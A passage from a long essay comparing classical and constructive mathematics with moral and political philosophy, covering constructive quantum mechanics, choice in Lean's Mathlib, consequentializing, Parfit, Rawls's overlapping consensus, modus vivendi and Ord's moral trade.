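The position operator meets Ye's condition. It multiplies a wave function f(x) by x, and the condition requires that for every wave function g we can find an f with x · f(x) + i · f(x) = g(x), where i is the square root of −1, and likewise with a minus sign. We can find f by dividing g(x) by x + i or x − i, neither of which is ever zero because x is real. Spitters also constructed an operator that satisfies the usual classical definition but fails the condition unless someone solves an open problem. So Hellman was right that the classical theorem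 covers more operators, but physicists don't seem to need the extra ones.

### Predictions that an experiment could test

Myrvold asked whether quantum mechanics makes any testable prediction that nobody could compute. In the spring example, experimenters can estimate the average energy over many measurements, but they don't observe the vector Tu. Apart from scaling u to length 1, the average energy is the sum of (1/n) · (1/4^kₙ), which is computable because the terms again include the factor 1/n.

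He did find a computable operator and a computable state for which no program can calculate the probability that a measurement gives a result strictly between 0 and 1. But the result 0 has a positive probability, so moving the end of the range slightly below 0 changes the answer by a large amount. No real instrument has perfectly sharp limits, so an experiment couldn't test the prediction. If neither end of the range is a result with positive probability, the probability for the range is computable.

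In the other examples Myrvold reviewed, non-computable results also came from discontinuities, where a tiny change in the conditions has a large effect. He suspected that this holds generally in physics but warned that hardly anyone had studied non-linear equations. As with Bishop's intermediate value theorem, the approximate version is constructive, and a laboratory cannot use anything more exact.

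The translations between classical and constructive systems give another reason to expect this. A statement such as "The calculated probability lies between 0.2499 and 0.2501" has a simple logical form once we have a program that calculates the probability. Classical proofs of such statements can usually be made constructive if we accept strong enough axioms about sets.

### Gleason's theorem

Hellman also argued in 1993 that Gleason's theorem, which Andrew Gleason proved in 1957, has no constructive proof. Richman's *Gleason's Theorem Has a Constructive Proof* (2000) states the three-dimensional case. Suppose f assigns a nonnegative number to each direction in space, and the numbers for any three directions at right angles to each other add up to the same total. Then f is a quadratic form, a combination of terms such as x² and xy. In quantum mechanics, this means that the probabilities of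 the possible results must follow the standard rule if they always add up to 1.

The wording of such a theorem matters. Classical mathematicians often describe a quadratic form by its principal axes, like the long and short axes of an ellipse, but there is no general constructive method for finding them. An ellipse that is very nearly a circle may be stretched a little along the x-axis or a little along a diagonal, and we may not know which. If the stretch depends on where the first counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture turns up, we can still compute the formula for the ellipse, but finding its axes even roughly would tell us something that nobody knows.

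In *A constructive formulation of Gleason's theorem* (1997), Helen Billinge restated a restricted form of the theorem in a way that classical mathematicians would consider equivalent to the usual statement and that avoids Hellman's counterexample. Two years later, Fred Richman and Douglas Bridges published a constructive proof of a "suitable classical reformulation", as Fouché (2021) calls it in *Logical and computational aspects of Gleason's theorem in probability theory*. *Generalizations of Kochen and Specker's Theorem and the Effectiveness of Gleason's Theorem* contains a second, shorter demonstration that such a proof exists.

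This did not settle the argument between Hellman and Bridges. The philosopher James Robert Brown had endorsed Hellman's claim in a book, and Bridges wrote to Brown that it was false. Brown (2000) reports in *Nominalist, predicativist, constructive physics* that Hellman saw the letter and did not change his position. Both can be right about the mathematics if they mean different statements by "Gleason's theorem". For physics, Bridges has the stronger case, because a physicist who wants probabilities can use the reformulated theorem.

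### What physics leaves open

Hellman's more lasting challenge may come from general relativity. In *Mathematical Constructivism in Spacetime* (1998), he argued that the singularity theorems of Stephen Hawking and Roger Penrose seem to be beyond constructive methods. These theorems show that under certain conditions, such as those inside a collapsing star, some path through spacetime must end. The usual proofs assume that every path can be continued and derive a contradiction, without identifying a path that ends. Hellman left open how far constructivists could get. A physicist might well be satisfied with the weaker constructive theorem that the paths can't all continue.

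Quantum theory may be a bigger problem for the philosophical thesis, held by some constructivists, that every truth is knowable. In *Quantum Epistemology and Constructivism*, Fraser, Nurgalieva and del Rio (2023) argue that the thesis fails if quantum theory is correct and its completely certain predictions count as knowledge. Their argument also works in intuitionistic logic, so constructivists can't avoid it by giving up excluded middle. But one can use Bishop's mathematics without holding the thesis.

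So far, physics has not forced a choice between classical and constructive mathematics. Constructivists have workable versions of the main tools of quantum mechanics, but it took them years to develop what physicists already had. A physicist with no interest in foundations has little reason to switch.

### Who pays for the constructive library

The same imbalance exists in Lean. Brasca and Clemente have to maintain modified copies of three libraries, including part of Lean's own core, while the originals keep changing. Other Lean users suggested an easier method, which Shuhao Song had already implemented. It leaves Mathlib unchanged, keeps the choice-free proofs in a separate file, and makes the axiom checker use them instead of Mathlib's. That avoids copying the library, but somebody still has to write the replacement proofs and keep them up to date.

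Mathlib's contributors use choice because it makes proofs shorter and because the automatic tactics use it anyway, not because they are hostile to constructive mathematics. They have also been willing to help. Anatole Dedecker, for example, has since changed Mathlib so that the number 2 no longer depends on choice. Such repairs don't inconvenience classical users, but an extra condition on hundreds of theorems would, and Brasca and Clemente don't see how to get that into the shared library.

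AI could help or hurt constructivists. Provers that learn from Mathlib will pick up its classical methods, and long machine-written proofs such as that of the Riemann hypothesis can depend on choice in places no human will read. But AI also makes it cheaper to rewrite classical proofs constructively. Meno's short proofs cost between 50 cents and $3 each. Constructivists have never had enough people to attempt all 171,522 classical declarations by hand, but at $3 apiece an AI attempt would cost about half a million dollars, which a research grant could cover. Many attempts would fail, since some of these theorems have no constructive proof and others are much harder than Meno's three.

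Lean keeps track of the difference between classical and constructive proofs, but it serves the people who care about that difference less well. It records exactly where choice was used, even if the user has never heard of Brouwer, and a constructivist can build on the parts that are free of it. But most users never look at the record, and a constructivist working in Mathlib can easily spend more time on repairs than on new mathematics. The record exists only because Lean's designers made choice a separate axiom. If they built excluded middle into the core logic, most users would hardly notice. Constructivists could move to Agda or Rocq, but they would have to leave Mathlib behind.

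## Whether moral theories can be translated into one another

Moral philosophers have something that looks like a translation between theories. They call it consequentializing. It starts from a theory of duties and builds a ranking of outcomes, so that an act is right under the original theory exactly when no alternative has a better outcome. If this always works, Kantians can restate all their verdicts in the form that consequentialists use. (Consequentialists, who include utilitarians, judge acts by how good their outcomes are.)

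### Turning a duty into a ranking

In *Structures of normative theories* (1993), Dreier restates moral theories in consequentialist terms by counting the features of an act that a theory treats as important among the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, the fact that a promise was broken counts as a bad consequence. Douglas Portmore argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that this works for any plausible theory.

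"Consequence" here covers everything that would be true if the person did the act, including the fact that they did it, so the consequences of lying include the lie itself. This is slightly broader than the word's usual meaning, but it isn't enough to reproduce an ordinary duty not to lie.

Suppose Anna can stop Ben and Carl from each telling a lie, but only by telling an equally serious lie herself. Many people who believe in duties think she must not. The two possible outcomes are:

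- H: Anna stays honest, and Ben and Carl both lie.
- L: Anna lies, and Ben and Carl don't.

If every lie is equally bad, L is better than H because it contains one lie instead of two, so Anna ought to lie. We could fix this by counting Anna's lies as three times as bad as anyone else's. But then, if the roles were reversed, Ben would have to lie to stop Anna from lying, and the duty forbids that too.

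No single ranking works for both Anna and Ben. The duty requires Anna to choose H, so H has to rank above L. Ben lies in H but not in L, so if he had the same choice, the duty would require him to choose L, and L would have to rank above H.

The usual solution is to give each person a separate ranking of outcomes. In Anna's ranking, one lie of her own is worse than any number of lies by other people, and in Ben's, one lie of his own is. Someone who isn't involved may still think L better than H. An outcome can be better relative to Anna without being better for her, since honesty may leave her much worse off. The rankings usually have to change over time too, because most theories of this kind forbid Anna to lie today even to prevent two lies of her own tomorrow.

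The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives an independent reason for such rankings: people have a special responsibility for their own actions. Mark Schroeder objects that "better relative to Anna" is a philosophers' invention. Consequentialism appeals to people largely because it seems odd to forbid someone to do what is best, and few people had any view about what is best-relative-to-someone before philosophers introduced the phrase.

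### Brown's three conditions

In *Consequentialize This*, Campbell Brown (2011) worked out exactly which moral theories fit a single ranking. He describes a choice by naming the person who chooses, i, and a finite set A of possible worlds, one for each thing i could do. He writes Rᵢ(A) for the worlds in A that i may bring about according to a given moral theory. Brown calls a theory consequentialist if there is exactly one ranking of all possible worlds such that Rᵢ(A) always consists of the worlds in A that are at least as good as every other world in A. The ranking must be transitive, and it must be complete, meaning that of any two worlds, one is at least as good as the other.

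He proves that a theory is consequentialist in this sense if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality.* Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A) for any two people i and j.
- *No moral dilemmas.* Rᵢ(A) is never empty.
- *Dominance.* Suppose x and y are both options in A and in B. If i may choose x from A but may not choose y, then i may not choose y from B either.

Any theory with such a ranking clearly meets the conditions. To prove the converse, Brown constructs a ranking in which world y is at least as good as world x if one may choose y when x and y are the only options. The ranking is complete because there are no dilemmas, so one may always choose at least one of the two. To show that it is transitive, suppose that y is at least as good as x, and z is at least as good as y, but z is not at least as good as x.

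1. Between x and z, one may choose x but not z. By dominance, one may not choose z from x, y and z.
2. If one could choose y from all three, dominance would also rule out z when the only options are y and z. But one may choose z there, because z is at least as good as y. So one may not choose y from the three.
3. By the same reasoning, one may not choose x from the three.

That leaves no permissible option, which is a moral dilemma, so the supposition was false. A similar argument shows that the ranking gives the right verdicts for larger sets, and agent neutrality makes the ranking the same for everyone.

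People hold theories that break each of these conditions. Anna's duty not to lie breaks agent neutrality. A theory with several absolute prohibitions allows dilemmas if someone can be in a situation where they can't obey them all. The view that an act only has to be good enough breaks dominance. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best alternative. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the option worth 80 is wrong. If we replace the 120 with 60, the threshold falls to 80, and both are right. So the option worth 80 is wrong in one case and right in the other, although the option worth 100 is available in both.

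Dreier replies that a theory with dilemmas isn't plausible anyway, so it doesn't matter if nobody can translate it. On agent neutrality, Brown considers giving each person their own ranking, but says there is then no single good for everyone to maximize. Too many combined rankings would fit the same verdicts, since no one's choice depends on whether Anna's outcomes rank above or below Ben's. Howard disagrees in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, arguing that duties like Anna's are consistent with a value that is the same for everyone.

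Brown was pleased with his result, because a consequentialism that could absorb every theory would have no content. His point about "the good" matters little to a translator, since separate rankings still give all the right verdicts. But separate rankings don't reduce conflict between people. Anna and Ben would work against each other just as they did before anyone translated their duties.

### Where the reasons go

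Even if a translation between moral theories preserves every verdict, it may lose the explanation of why an act is wrong. E.F. Carritt and W.D. Ross raised this objection early in the twentieth century. They thought that if broken promises are bad, it is only because breaking promises is wrong, so the badness can't explain the wrongness.

In Christopher Howard's example, the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Most people who think you should refuse would say the reason is the sixth person, whom you would be using as a mere means. Once their view is consequentialized, killing the sixth person is wrong because you ought to prefer a world in which you haven't killed anyone, which sounds like a concern for your own innocence. Defenders of consequentializing answer that you ought to prefer that world because you owe the sixth person respect. This keeps the original reason,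 but a Kantian can fairly ask why we then need to rank outcomes.

One can also translate in the other direction. Kantians believe that we must treat humanity as an end in itself. To "Kantianize" utilitarianism, we add that an act treats humanity as an end in itself if and only if it produces the most happiness. Benjamin Sachs suggested the even cruder method of turning every verdict of a consequentialist theory into a separate commandment, such as "Don't kill Jones". Shelly Kagan dismissed a similar procedure as a shopping list. Marius Baumann's *Going Algorithmic* suggests tidying up the list with duties that can outweigh one another, but notes that some principles can't be reinterpreted to fit every verdict. If acts are right because they benefit God's chosen people, and we know who those people are, no reinterpretation will yield the utilitarian verdict that they should sometimes suffer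 for the benefit of others.

### Comparison with the negative translation

Dreier thinks that a moral theory and its consequentialist counterpart are the same theory in two notations, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Baumann compares them to rival scientific theories that fit the same data. Consequentializing looks worse when compared with the negative translation, a comparison that neither of them draws.

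Consequentializing resembles the negative translation, which keeps classical theorems provable but loses the methods for finding the objects proved to exist. Consequentializing keeps a moral theory's verdicts but loses, or at least hides, the reasons for them. In both cases, people who cared most about what was lost can deny that the translation captures what they meant.

However, the rules of the negative translation depend only on a statement's form, so we can translate a statement before anyone knows whether it is provable. The general recipe for consequentializing starts from a moral theory's verdicts and ranks the outcomes of permitted acts above those of forbidden ones. Kantians would have to settle every case before building this ranking, and would then learn nothing new from it. Constructivists gain new theorems from classical proofs of Π⁰₂ statements, and also recover the lost methods.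 But nobody can recover a moral theory's reasons from its verdicts, because many different theories give the same verdicts.

The negative translation also connects two systems that people already used, whereas consequentializing produces a new theory with a ranking that perhaps nobody believes in. The new theory gives utilitarians who think that only well-being matters no further reason to want Anna to stay honest. It is as if a logician added excluded middle to constructive arithmetic, called the result constructive, and claimed to have translated classical arithmetic.

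Theories of duty often lack rules for what to do when we are unsure of the facts, while decision theorists have precise methods for weighing uncertain outcomes. Seth Lazar uses the recipe to consequentialize his own theory of duties so that he can apply those methods to it. This is the closest thing here to a shared tool, and it can produce verdicts that he didn't put in. But the original verdicts determine only how the outcomes rank, and to weigh risks we also need to know how much better one outcome is than another. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes an absolute ban on lying as an infinite disvalue that each person attaches to their own lies. If we treat killing an innocent person the same way, even the smallest chance of doing so outweighs every finite benefit, so nobody may take the risk of driving a car.

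### Parfit's mountain

The British philosopher Derek Parfit looked for something more like a common core. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three theories support the same principles:

- Kantians should follow the principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws.
- Rule consequentialists should follow the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them.
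- Contractualists, such as T.M. Scanlon, should follow the principles that no one could reasonably reject.

Parfit concluded that Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists "are climbing the same mountain on different sides". He claimed that everyone has strong impartial reasons to want things to go best, and that nobody's personal reasons outweigh these, so everyone could rationally will the principles that make things go best. He also argued that there are no other principles everyone could rationally will. He inferred that the Kantian and rule-consequentialist principles are the same, and he thought it very likely that they are also the contractualist principles, the ones no one could reasonably reject.

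The argument depends heavily on the claim about personal reasons. Suppose the best rule for rescuers is to save the larger group, and your child is in the smaller one. For Parfit's argument to work, it must be rational for you to choose that rule anyway. Michael Otsuka and Kieran Setiya, among others, have challenged his views about reasons. Scanlon objected that Parfit's Kantianism isn't really Kantian, because Kant starts from what it is to be rational and derives reasons from that, while Parfit starts from reasons.

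Baumann (2021), in *In Search of the Trinity*, grants Parfit all of this but argues that the agreement doesn't support the view that there are moral truths, as Parfit hoped it would. Parfit held that we can't rationally keep a belief that equally competent people reject, unless we have some reason to think we are more likely to be right. But the three theories still give different explanations of why acts are wrong, and if their verdicts are identical, no case could show which explanation is correct. Baumann concludes that, by Parfit's own standard, we should believe none of the theories.

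Parfit also combined the theories into the Triple Theory, under which an act is wrong if and only if a principle that passes all three tests disallows it. He called this theory "only one-third Consequentialist" and said that its explanation of why we ought to follow the principles isn't consequentialist. Baumann replies that a consequentialist who gives up the consequentialist explanation has given up consequentialism, so combining the theories doesn't reconcile their supporters.

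For coexistence, though, three theories that give the same verdicts but different explanations would be close to ideal. Their adherents could act together even if they never agreed on the explanations. Anyone who minds such disagreement less than Parfit did wouldn't be troubled by it.

Parfit, however, gets his agreement by revising the theories first. He leaves out utilitarians who judge each act directly by its own consequences, and Kantians would have to accept his account of reasons. People could therefore converge in his way only after changing their minds about much of what divided them, whereas classical mathematicians could use Bishop's theorems without revising anything.

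### Agreeing on the case and not on the theory

Courts usually manage with less agreement than Parfit wanted. Sunstein (1994) argues in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* that legal systems that work well rely on incompletely theorized agreements, in which people accept a result and a narrow reason for it without agreeing on a deeper theory. For example, people may support a law protecting endangered species because they think we have obligations to nature, because the species keep an ecosystem stable, or because a rare plant might yield a medicine.

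Judges have to decide many cases quickly and go on working together afterwards. Sunstein thinks they do this better, and show each other more respect, if they don't attack one another's deepest commitments unnecessarily. He quotes Stephen Breyer on why the US Sentencing Commission relied on history instead of working out a rational scale of punishments. Breyer said that if you ask your friends to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserve, their lists won't match.

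People can also agree only on abstract principles, and Sunstein says this kind of agreement interested John Rawls more. For example, nearly everyone thinks that murder is wrong, but people still disagree about abortion.

In 1974 the US Congress created a national commission to recommend rules for research on human subjects. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked on its staff, and Albert Jonsen was one of its eleven members. Toulmin recalled in *Equity and Principles* that the commissioners nearly always came close to agreement, even on detailed recommendations, as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), he and Jonsen reported that the commissioners could not agree on why they agreed, and that their views diverged when the discussion turned to principles.

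The story suited Jonsen and Toulmin, who were defending casuistry, the method of reasoning from case to case. But the commissioners did agree on some principles. As the National Academies point out, the commission's Belmont Report set out the general principles on which its recommendations rested. The three principles, respect for persons, beneficence and justice, are broad enough that a Kantian and a utilitarian could accept all of them and still weigh them differently.

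Agreements like these can be fragile. If botanists showed that a rare plant had no medical use, people who had wanted to protect it only for that reason would no longer have a reason to. Stable coexistence, as defined at the start, has to survive moderate changes in knowledge, but people who agree for different reasons may stop agreeing when they learn something new. They may also keep agreeing for decades if their reasons don't depend on the same facts, and we usually can't tell in advance which will happen.

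### No theorem about where frameworks agree

In arithmetic, we know in advance that PA and HA prove the same Π⁰₂ statements. Nobody has a theorem like this about moral frameworks. Such a theorem would have to define a class of moral questions by their form and show that Kantians and utilitarians must answer every question in the class the same way.

Moral frameworks can disagree even about choices in which one option is better than the alternatives for everyone affected, though these may be the most promising class for finding agreement. Utilitarians have to pick that option. If it is a lie, such as telling a dying man that his missing son is safe, anyone who shares Kant's own strict view of lying has to refuse.

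We could define the common core as the verdicts all the frameworks share. Such a core exists, but we would have to work through each new case in every framework to learn whether it belongs. Bishop's core is more useful because its methods of proof guarantee results that the other schools accept. A moral equivalent would be a set of rules for reasoning that could never lead to a verdict that any framework rejects. The narrow reasons that judges give are perhaps the nearest thing we have, but they have no such guarantee.

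### Intuitionistic logic for moral questions

Perhaps morality should borrow the constructivists' logic instead of their translations. The British philosopher Crispin Wright has proposed intuitionistic logic for subjects in which the truth cannot lie beyond what we could know. Humour is a plausible example, since it would be strange to call a joke funny if nobody could ever find it funny. Some people think the same about morality, and hold that an act can't be wrong if nobody could ever come to know that it is. Wright's argument, which he set out in *On Being in a Quandary* (2001), goes roughly like this:

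1. In such a subject, if P is true, it is possible to know P, and if not-P is true, it is possible to know not-P.
2. By excluded middle, either P or not-P is true.
3. So, for every P, it is possible to know P or possible to know not-P.
4. But we have no guarantee that every question in the subject has an answer we could know.
5. So we aren't entitled to assert excluded middle for the subject in general.

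Wright's argument resembles Brouwer's argument of 1908, but it doesn't require anyone to believe in mental constructions. Wright declines to assert excluded middle, but he doesn't say it is false.

The choice between classical and intuitionistic logic would change what an onlooker may conclude about a moral dispute. Suppose Vera thinks that a certain lie is wrong, Otto thinks that it isn't, and neither is mistaken. If the lie is wrong, Otto is mistaken, so the lie is not wrong. But then Vera is mistaken, which is a contradiction. It is therefore false that neither is mistaken, and every step so far is intuitionistically valid. A classical logician then concludes that one of them is mistaken. An intuitionist can't conclude this without some way to find out which one, and so can decline to say that either is mistaken without claiming that both are right.

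This kind of tolerance is attractive, but it doesn't make the frameworks compatible. Vera and Otto still contradict each other, and intuitionistic logic rules out contradictions just as classical logic does. A utilitarian reasons that acts with the best outcome are right and that this lie has the best outcome, so it is right. A strict Kantian reasons that all lies are wrong and that this is a lie, so it is wrong. Neither argument uses excluded middle, so both remain valid in intuitionistic logic. PA and HA don't conflict in this way because they differ only in logic, while Kantians and utilitarians differ in their axioms.

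Wright's first premise isn't neutral between the frameworks, either. Some utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that actually turns out best over the whole future, and quite possibly nobody could ever know which act that is. They would have to reject the premise, so anyone who adopts intuitionistic logic for ethics on Wright's grounds has already sided against them.

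## When moral frameworks demand incompatible acts

Classical and constructive mathematicians seldom interfere with each other, because both can keep proving theorems. They did fight over the journal *Mathematische Annalen*, partly because only one camp could control it. Moral frameworks often conflict in this way, because one may require a person to tell a lie that another forbids, and the person can't obey both. In *Mathematical and moral disagreement* (2019), Silvia Jonas argues that people who believe in mathematical truths can accept several rival theories as true, while people who believe in moral truths cannot.

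### Could there be several moral universes?

Jonas answers certain moral realists, who hold that some moral statements are true whatever anyone's attitude to them. Critics think deep moral disagreement counts against realism. David Enoch replies that when people disagree about arithmetic, we assume somebody has made a mistake, and that realists may assume the same about ethics.

Jonas agrees that mathematicians disagree about fundamental matters, but denies that one of them must be mistaken. Apart from excluded middle, her main example is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed between them that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. Joel David Hamkins concludes that there are many universes of sets, and that the hypothesis is true in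 some and false in others. Mark Balaguer goes further and holds that every logically possible mathematical object exists. These objects can all exist together because they take up no space. If Hamkins or Balaguer is right, set theorists who seem to contradict each other may be exploring different parts of mathematics, and may disagree only about which part is more beautiful or more useful.

Balaguer still counts a statement as plainly true if it holds in the structure that people intend to talk about. "2 + 2 = 4" is plainly true because it holds of the whole numbers. For sets, there may be no single intended structure.

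Jonas then tries to do the same for morality. Peter thinks that death is the appropriate punishment for people who murder for pleasure, and Mary thinks that life imprisonment is. For both to be right, Mary's claim would have to be true in one "moral universe" and false in another. Jonas argues that this can't work:

1. A moral universe might consist of the norms of a culture, a religion or a person. Moral truth would then depend on people's attitudes, which realists deny.
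2. It might instead consist of a complete and consistent set of moral facts that don't depend on attitudes. But realists think that only one such set is the correct one.
3. People use moral discourse to decide what to do and to coordinate with each other. If they accepted several systems that contradict one another, it could no longer serve this purpose.
4. The actual world is to ethics what the whole numbers are to arithmetic. Peter and Mary disagree about what to do in the actual world, so they can't retreat to separate structures as set theorists can.

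The second step is weak. Jonas herself says that it would beg the question to assume that every moral statement has just one truth value, and this step comes close to assuming it. A pluralist could answer that all the sets are equally correct. So the argument depends mostly on the last two steps.

Her account of mathematics also fits set theory better than the dispute over excluded middle, which extends even to the whole numbers. Peano and Heyting arithmetic are compatible because Heyting arithmetic doesn't refute anything that Peano arithmetic proves. The Russian constructivists, however, deny that every program either halts or runs forever, and to reconcile them with classical mathematicians we have to read "or" in two ways. But reading "appropriate" in two ways wouldn't help Peter and Mary, because the state will either execute the murderer or not.

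### Clarke-Doane's pluralism about "ought"

Justin Clarke-Doane accepts the kind of pluralism that Jonas rejects, but it does little to settle what the state should do in Peter and Mary's case. In his *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (2024), he considers a rival to "ought", which we can write "ought\*". People could use it to praise, blame and guide action as they use "ought", but it would apply to different acts. Perhaps Peter is right about what the state ought to do, and Mary is right about what it ought\* to do. Both have then said something true, but the state still has to choose between the acts. Critics of logical pluralism similarly ask what we should conclude when an argument is valid in one correct logic and invalid in another.

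Clarke-Doane infers that no moral fact can settle what to do. Sarah McGrath objects that "ought" may have no such rivals. Clarke-Doane answers that we could still ask whether to be guided by moral facts at all, since someone who sees a drowning child doesn't first need to establish that helping would be good. *The Normative Pluriverse* also uses pluralism about moral properties to raise a difficulty for realists, but it criticizes how Clarke-Doane presents the difficulty and offers an improved version.

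In his *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024), Clarke-Doane compares the axiom of choice to Euclid's parallel postulate, which holds in some geometries and fails in others. Mathematicians can study both kinds of geometry, but he says practical questions need a single answer because "we can only do one thing". He and Jonas disagree about whether there could be several sets of moral facts, but Peter and Mary face the same conflict on either account.

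### Sharing a decision without sharing a theory

Jonas moves rather quickly from the need to coordinate to the need for a single moral system. She quotes Mark Timmons, who says only that people would evolve "more or less shared" normative systems. Drivers have to keep to the same side of the road, but they can have different reasons. Peter and Mary need some way to decide whether the state executes murderers, and a vote would do. If Mary loses, she can obey the law and still think it is wrong.

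This works only if Mary has a reason to accept a vote that goes against her. She may think citizens have a duty to obey fair procedures, or that resistance would do more harm than good. If she thinks neither, or if her job is to carry out the execution, a shared procedure won't settle the matter for her.

Clarke-Doane's remark that we can do only one thing applies to a single person or government facing a single choice. Different governments can act differently. Michigan has had no death penalty for murder since 1847, while Texas still carries out executions, so Peter could live in Texas and Mary in Michigan.

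Separate jurisdictions suit people who care mainly about how their own community lives. Mary believes that no state should execute anyone, so they don't suit her. Disputes also cross borders. In 1989 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain would violate Jens Soering's rights if it extradited him to Virginia, where he risked years on death row. Britain handed him over only after the American authorities agreed not to try him for a capital offence.

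The Peace of Augsburg relied on separate jurisdictions too. Each prince could choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his own territory, and subjects who disagreed could move away. But a border between moral systems protects people only as long as both sides respect it.

### Rawls on treaties and consensus

The American philosopher John Rawls tried to explain what could make people respect such an arrangement permanently. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he begins by observing that free people go on disagreeing about religion, morality and the purpose of life. He thinks this disagreement is a lasting feature of democracy, because only an oppressive state could keep everyone loyal to one doctrine.

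One way to live with such disagreement is a modus vivendi, which Rawls compares to a treaty between hostile states. Each state keeps the treaty because breaking it would not be in its interest, but is ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions change. Toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century was, or would have been, such an arrangement. Both sides believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so whichever became dominant would have stopped tolerating the other.

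Rawls's alternative is an overlapping consensus, in which people with different doctrines support the same principles of political justice, each for moral reasons of their own. He imagines three groups:

- Religious believers whose faith itself teaches toleration.
- Followers of Immanuel Kant or John Stuart Mill, who derive the basic liberties from a general theory of autonomy or individuality.
- People with no general theory, who think that the political values are important enough to outweigh whatever normally conflicts with them.

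Rawls calls the shared principles "theorems, as it were", at which the different doctrines meet. They resemble the theorems of Bishop-style mathematics, except that nothing guarantees the doctrines will meet. He admits that an overlapping consensus is often plainly impossible until people change some of their firmest beliefs. He also limits the principles to a society's main political, social and economic institutions, so they don't settle whether Anna may lie to prevent two other lies.

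Rawls tests stability by asking whether an agreement would survive a shift in power. In an overlapping consensus, the believers in his example would still support toleration if they became a large majority, because their faith requires it. In a modus vivendi, a group that became strong enough to win would lose its old reason to hold back. Rawls concludes that only an overlapping consensus is really stable.

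This is close to the third part of our definition of stable coexistence, except that Rawls's argument covers changes in numbers and power but not in knowledge. He says support will last as long as people affirm their doctrines and don't revise them, so a discovery that led the believers to reinterpret their faith could still end the consensus.

Rawls also doubts that utilitarians can belong to the overlapping consensus. If restricting some people's basic liberties would produce the most welfare, which their theory doesn't rule out, they would have to support it. He hopes that they can revise the theory, perhaps by treating firm liberties as the best means to welfare in the long run. If they can't, utilitarianism, one of the two frameworks this comparison started with, could join only in a modus vivendi.

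### Defending the modus vivendi

*Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* (Basu, 2021) surveys Rawls's critics. John Gray and David McCabe think that an overlapping consensus leaves too little room for the variety of things people value. Gray wants liberals to aim for peace between ways of life that will never agree, including some that aren't liberal. John Horton and other political realists reject the search for a moral consensus and see managing conflict as the main task of politics. Many of these critics allow a modus vivendi to rest on custom and personal values as well as interest. This makes it more attractive but doesn't answer Rawls's claim that an agreement based on interest alone would collapse when power shifted.

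Scott Hershovitz and Jacqueline Basu do answer it. Hershovitz argues that well-designed institutions can give even selfish people enough reason to keep the agreement. Basu objects to Rawls's comparison with a treaty because citizens of a democracy, unlike states that sign a treaty, live under a shared government and expect to take turns controlling it. A party that loses an election has a reason to accept the result if it expects to win later ones.

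Suppose, for illustration, that a term in government is worth 10 to a party and a term in opposition is worth 6. If the party wins half the elections, it averages 8 a term. Suppose also that a successful coup would bring it 10 in every term from then on, and a failed one 0. A party that looks far enough ahead will attempt a coup only if its chance of success is above 80%. If enough other citizens are ready to resist, most gains in strength won't bring its chance of success near 80%.

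Basu thinks people will be willing to defend others' rights because each wants others to defend theirs later. She draws on the political scientists Sonia Mittal and Barry Weingast, who argue that citizens must defend even the parts of the agreement that benefit only other people. But each has a reason to do so only if they expect the rest to join in, and an unforeseen shock could destroy that expectation.

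Moral disagreement makes a coup more tempting. If our party regards what its rivals do in government as an outrage, a term in opposition might be worth −10 to it and a failed coup −16, again 6 lower. Its average under democracy falls to 0, and a coup becomes worth attempting if the chance of success is above about 62%. Basu has shown that Rawls was too quick to call every modus vivendi unstable, but her case is strongest where people can tolerate losing.

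Rawls himself thought one arrangement could grow into the other. Basu recounts that he expected people to accept democratic institutions at first only to avoid civil war. If the institutions work well for long enough, people see their opponents keep to the rules and begin to trust them, and in time many come to value the rules themselves. If he is right, even someone who shares all of Rawls's doubts about a modus vivendi may find one worth having if it lasts a generation or two.

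### Moral trade

People who disagree on moral principles may still be able to make a deal. In *Moral Trade* (2015), Toby Ord describes exchanges made possible by people's different moral views. In one example, Victoria worries about the suffering of farm animals, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Both think the deal makes the world better, even though neither has changed the other's mind.

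Trade can work even between opponents. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one for gun control. Each values $1,000 for their own side at +10, $1,000 for the other side at −10, and $1,000 for the charity Oxfam at +3. If they go ahead, the donations cancel out and each values the result at 0. If both give to Oxfam instead, each values the result at +6.

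They don't have to agree about the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, the opposing donation counts as only −5, and each scores the original plan as +5, which is still less than 6. Ord calculates that the deal is then worthwhile if money for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as money for one's own campaign.

A deal can be possible even when every simple form of cooperation would leave somebody worse off. Two people might each do 5 units of good, by their own standards, if they work alone on a Sunday. If they work together on one person's project, that person scores the result as 12 and the other scores it as 4. Neither will agree to join the other's project outright, but if they toss a coin to choose the project, each can expect 8 on average. They could also alternate from week to week, or one could compensate the other with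 a donation.

None of these methods will help if one side regards the other's practice as an atrocity and has to consent to it. Suppose a state has no death penalty, and can restore it only with the votes of both Peter's party and Mary's. In return for Mary's votes, Peter's party would move at most $50 million from its own spending plans to hospitals. Mary's party regards executions as murder by the state, and would want at least $5 billion for hospitals before it accepted them. No sum would satisfy both parties, and if Mary's party thinks that no benefit could ever justify an execution, it would refuse any sum. It would also reject a coin toss, because it would consider even a 50% chance of an atrocity far too high.

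Suppose instead that the state already has the death penalty. With the same figures, Mary's party would give up a great deal to end executions, and Peter's party would agree for $50 million. So whether a trade is possible can depend on what will happen without one, which Ord calls the default.

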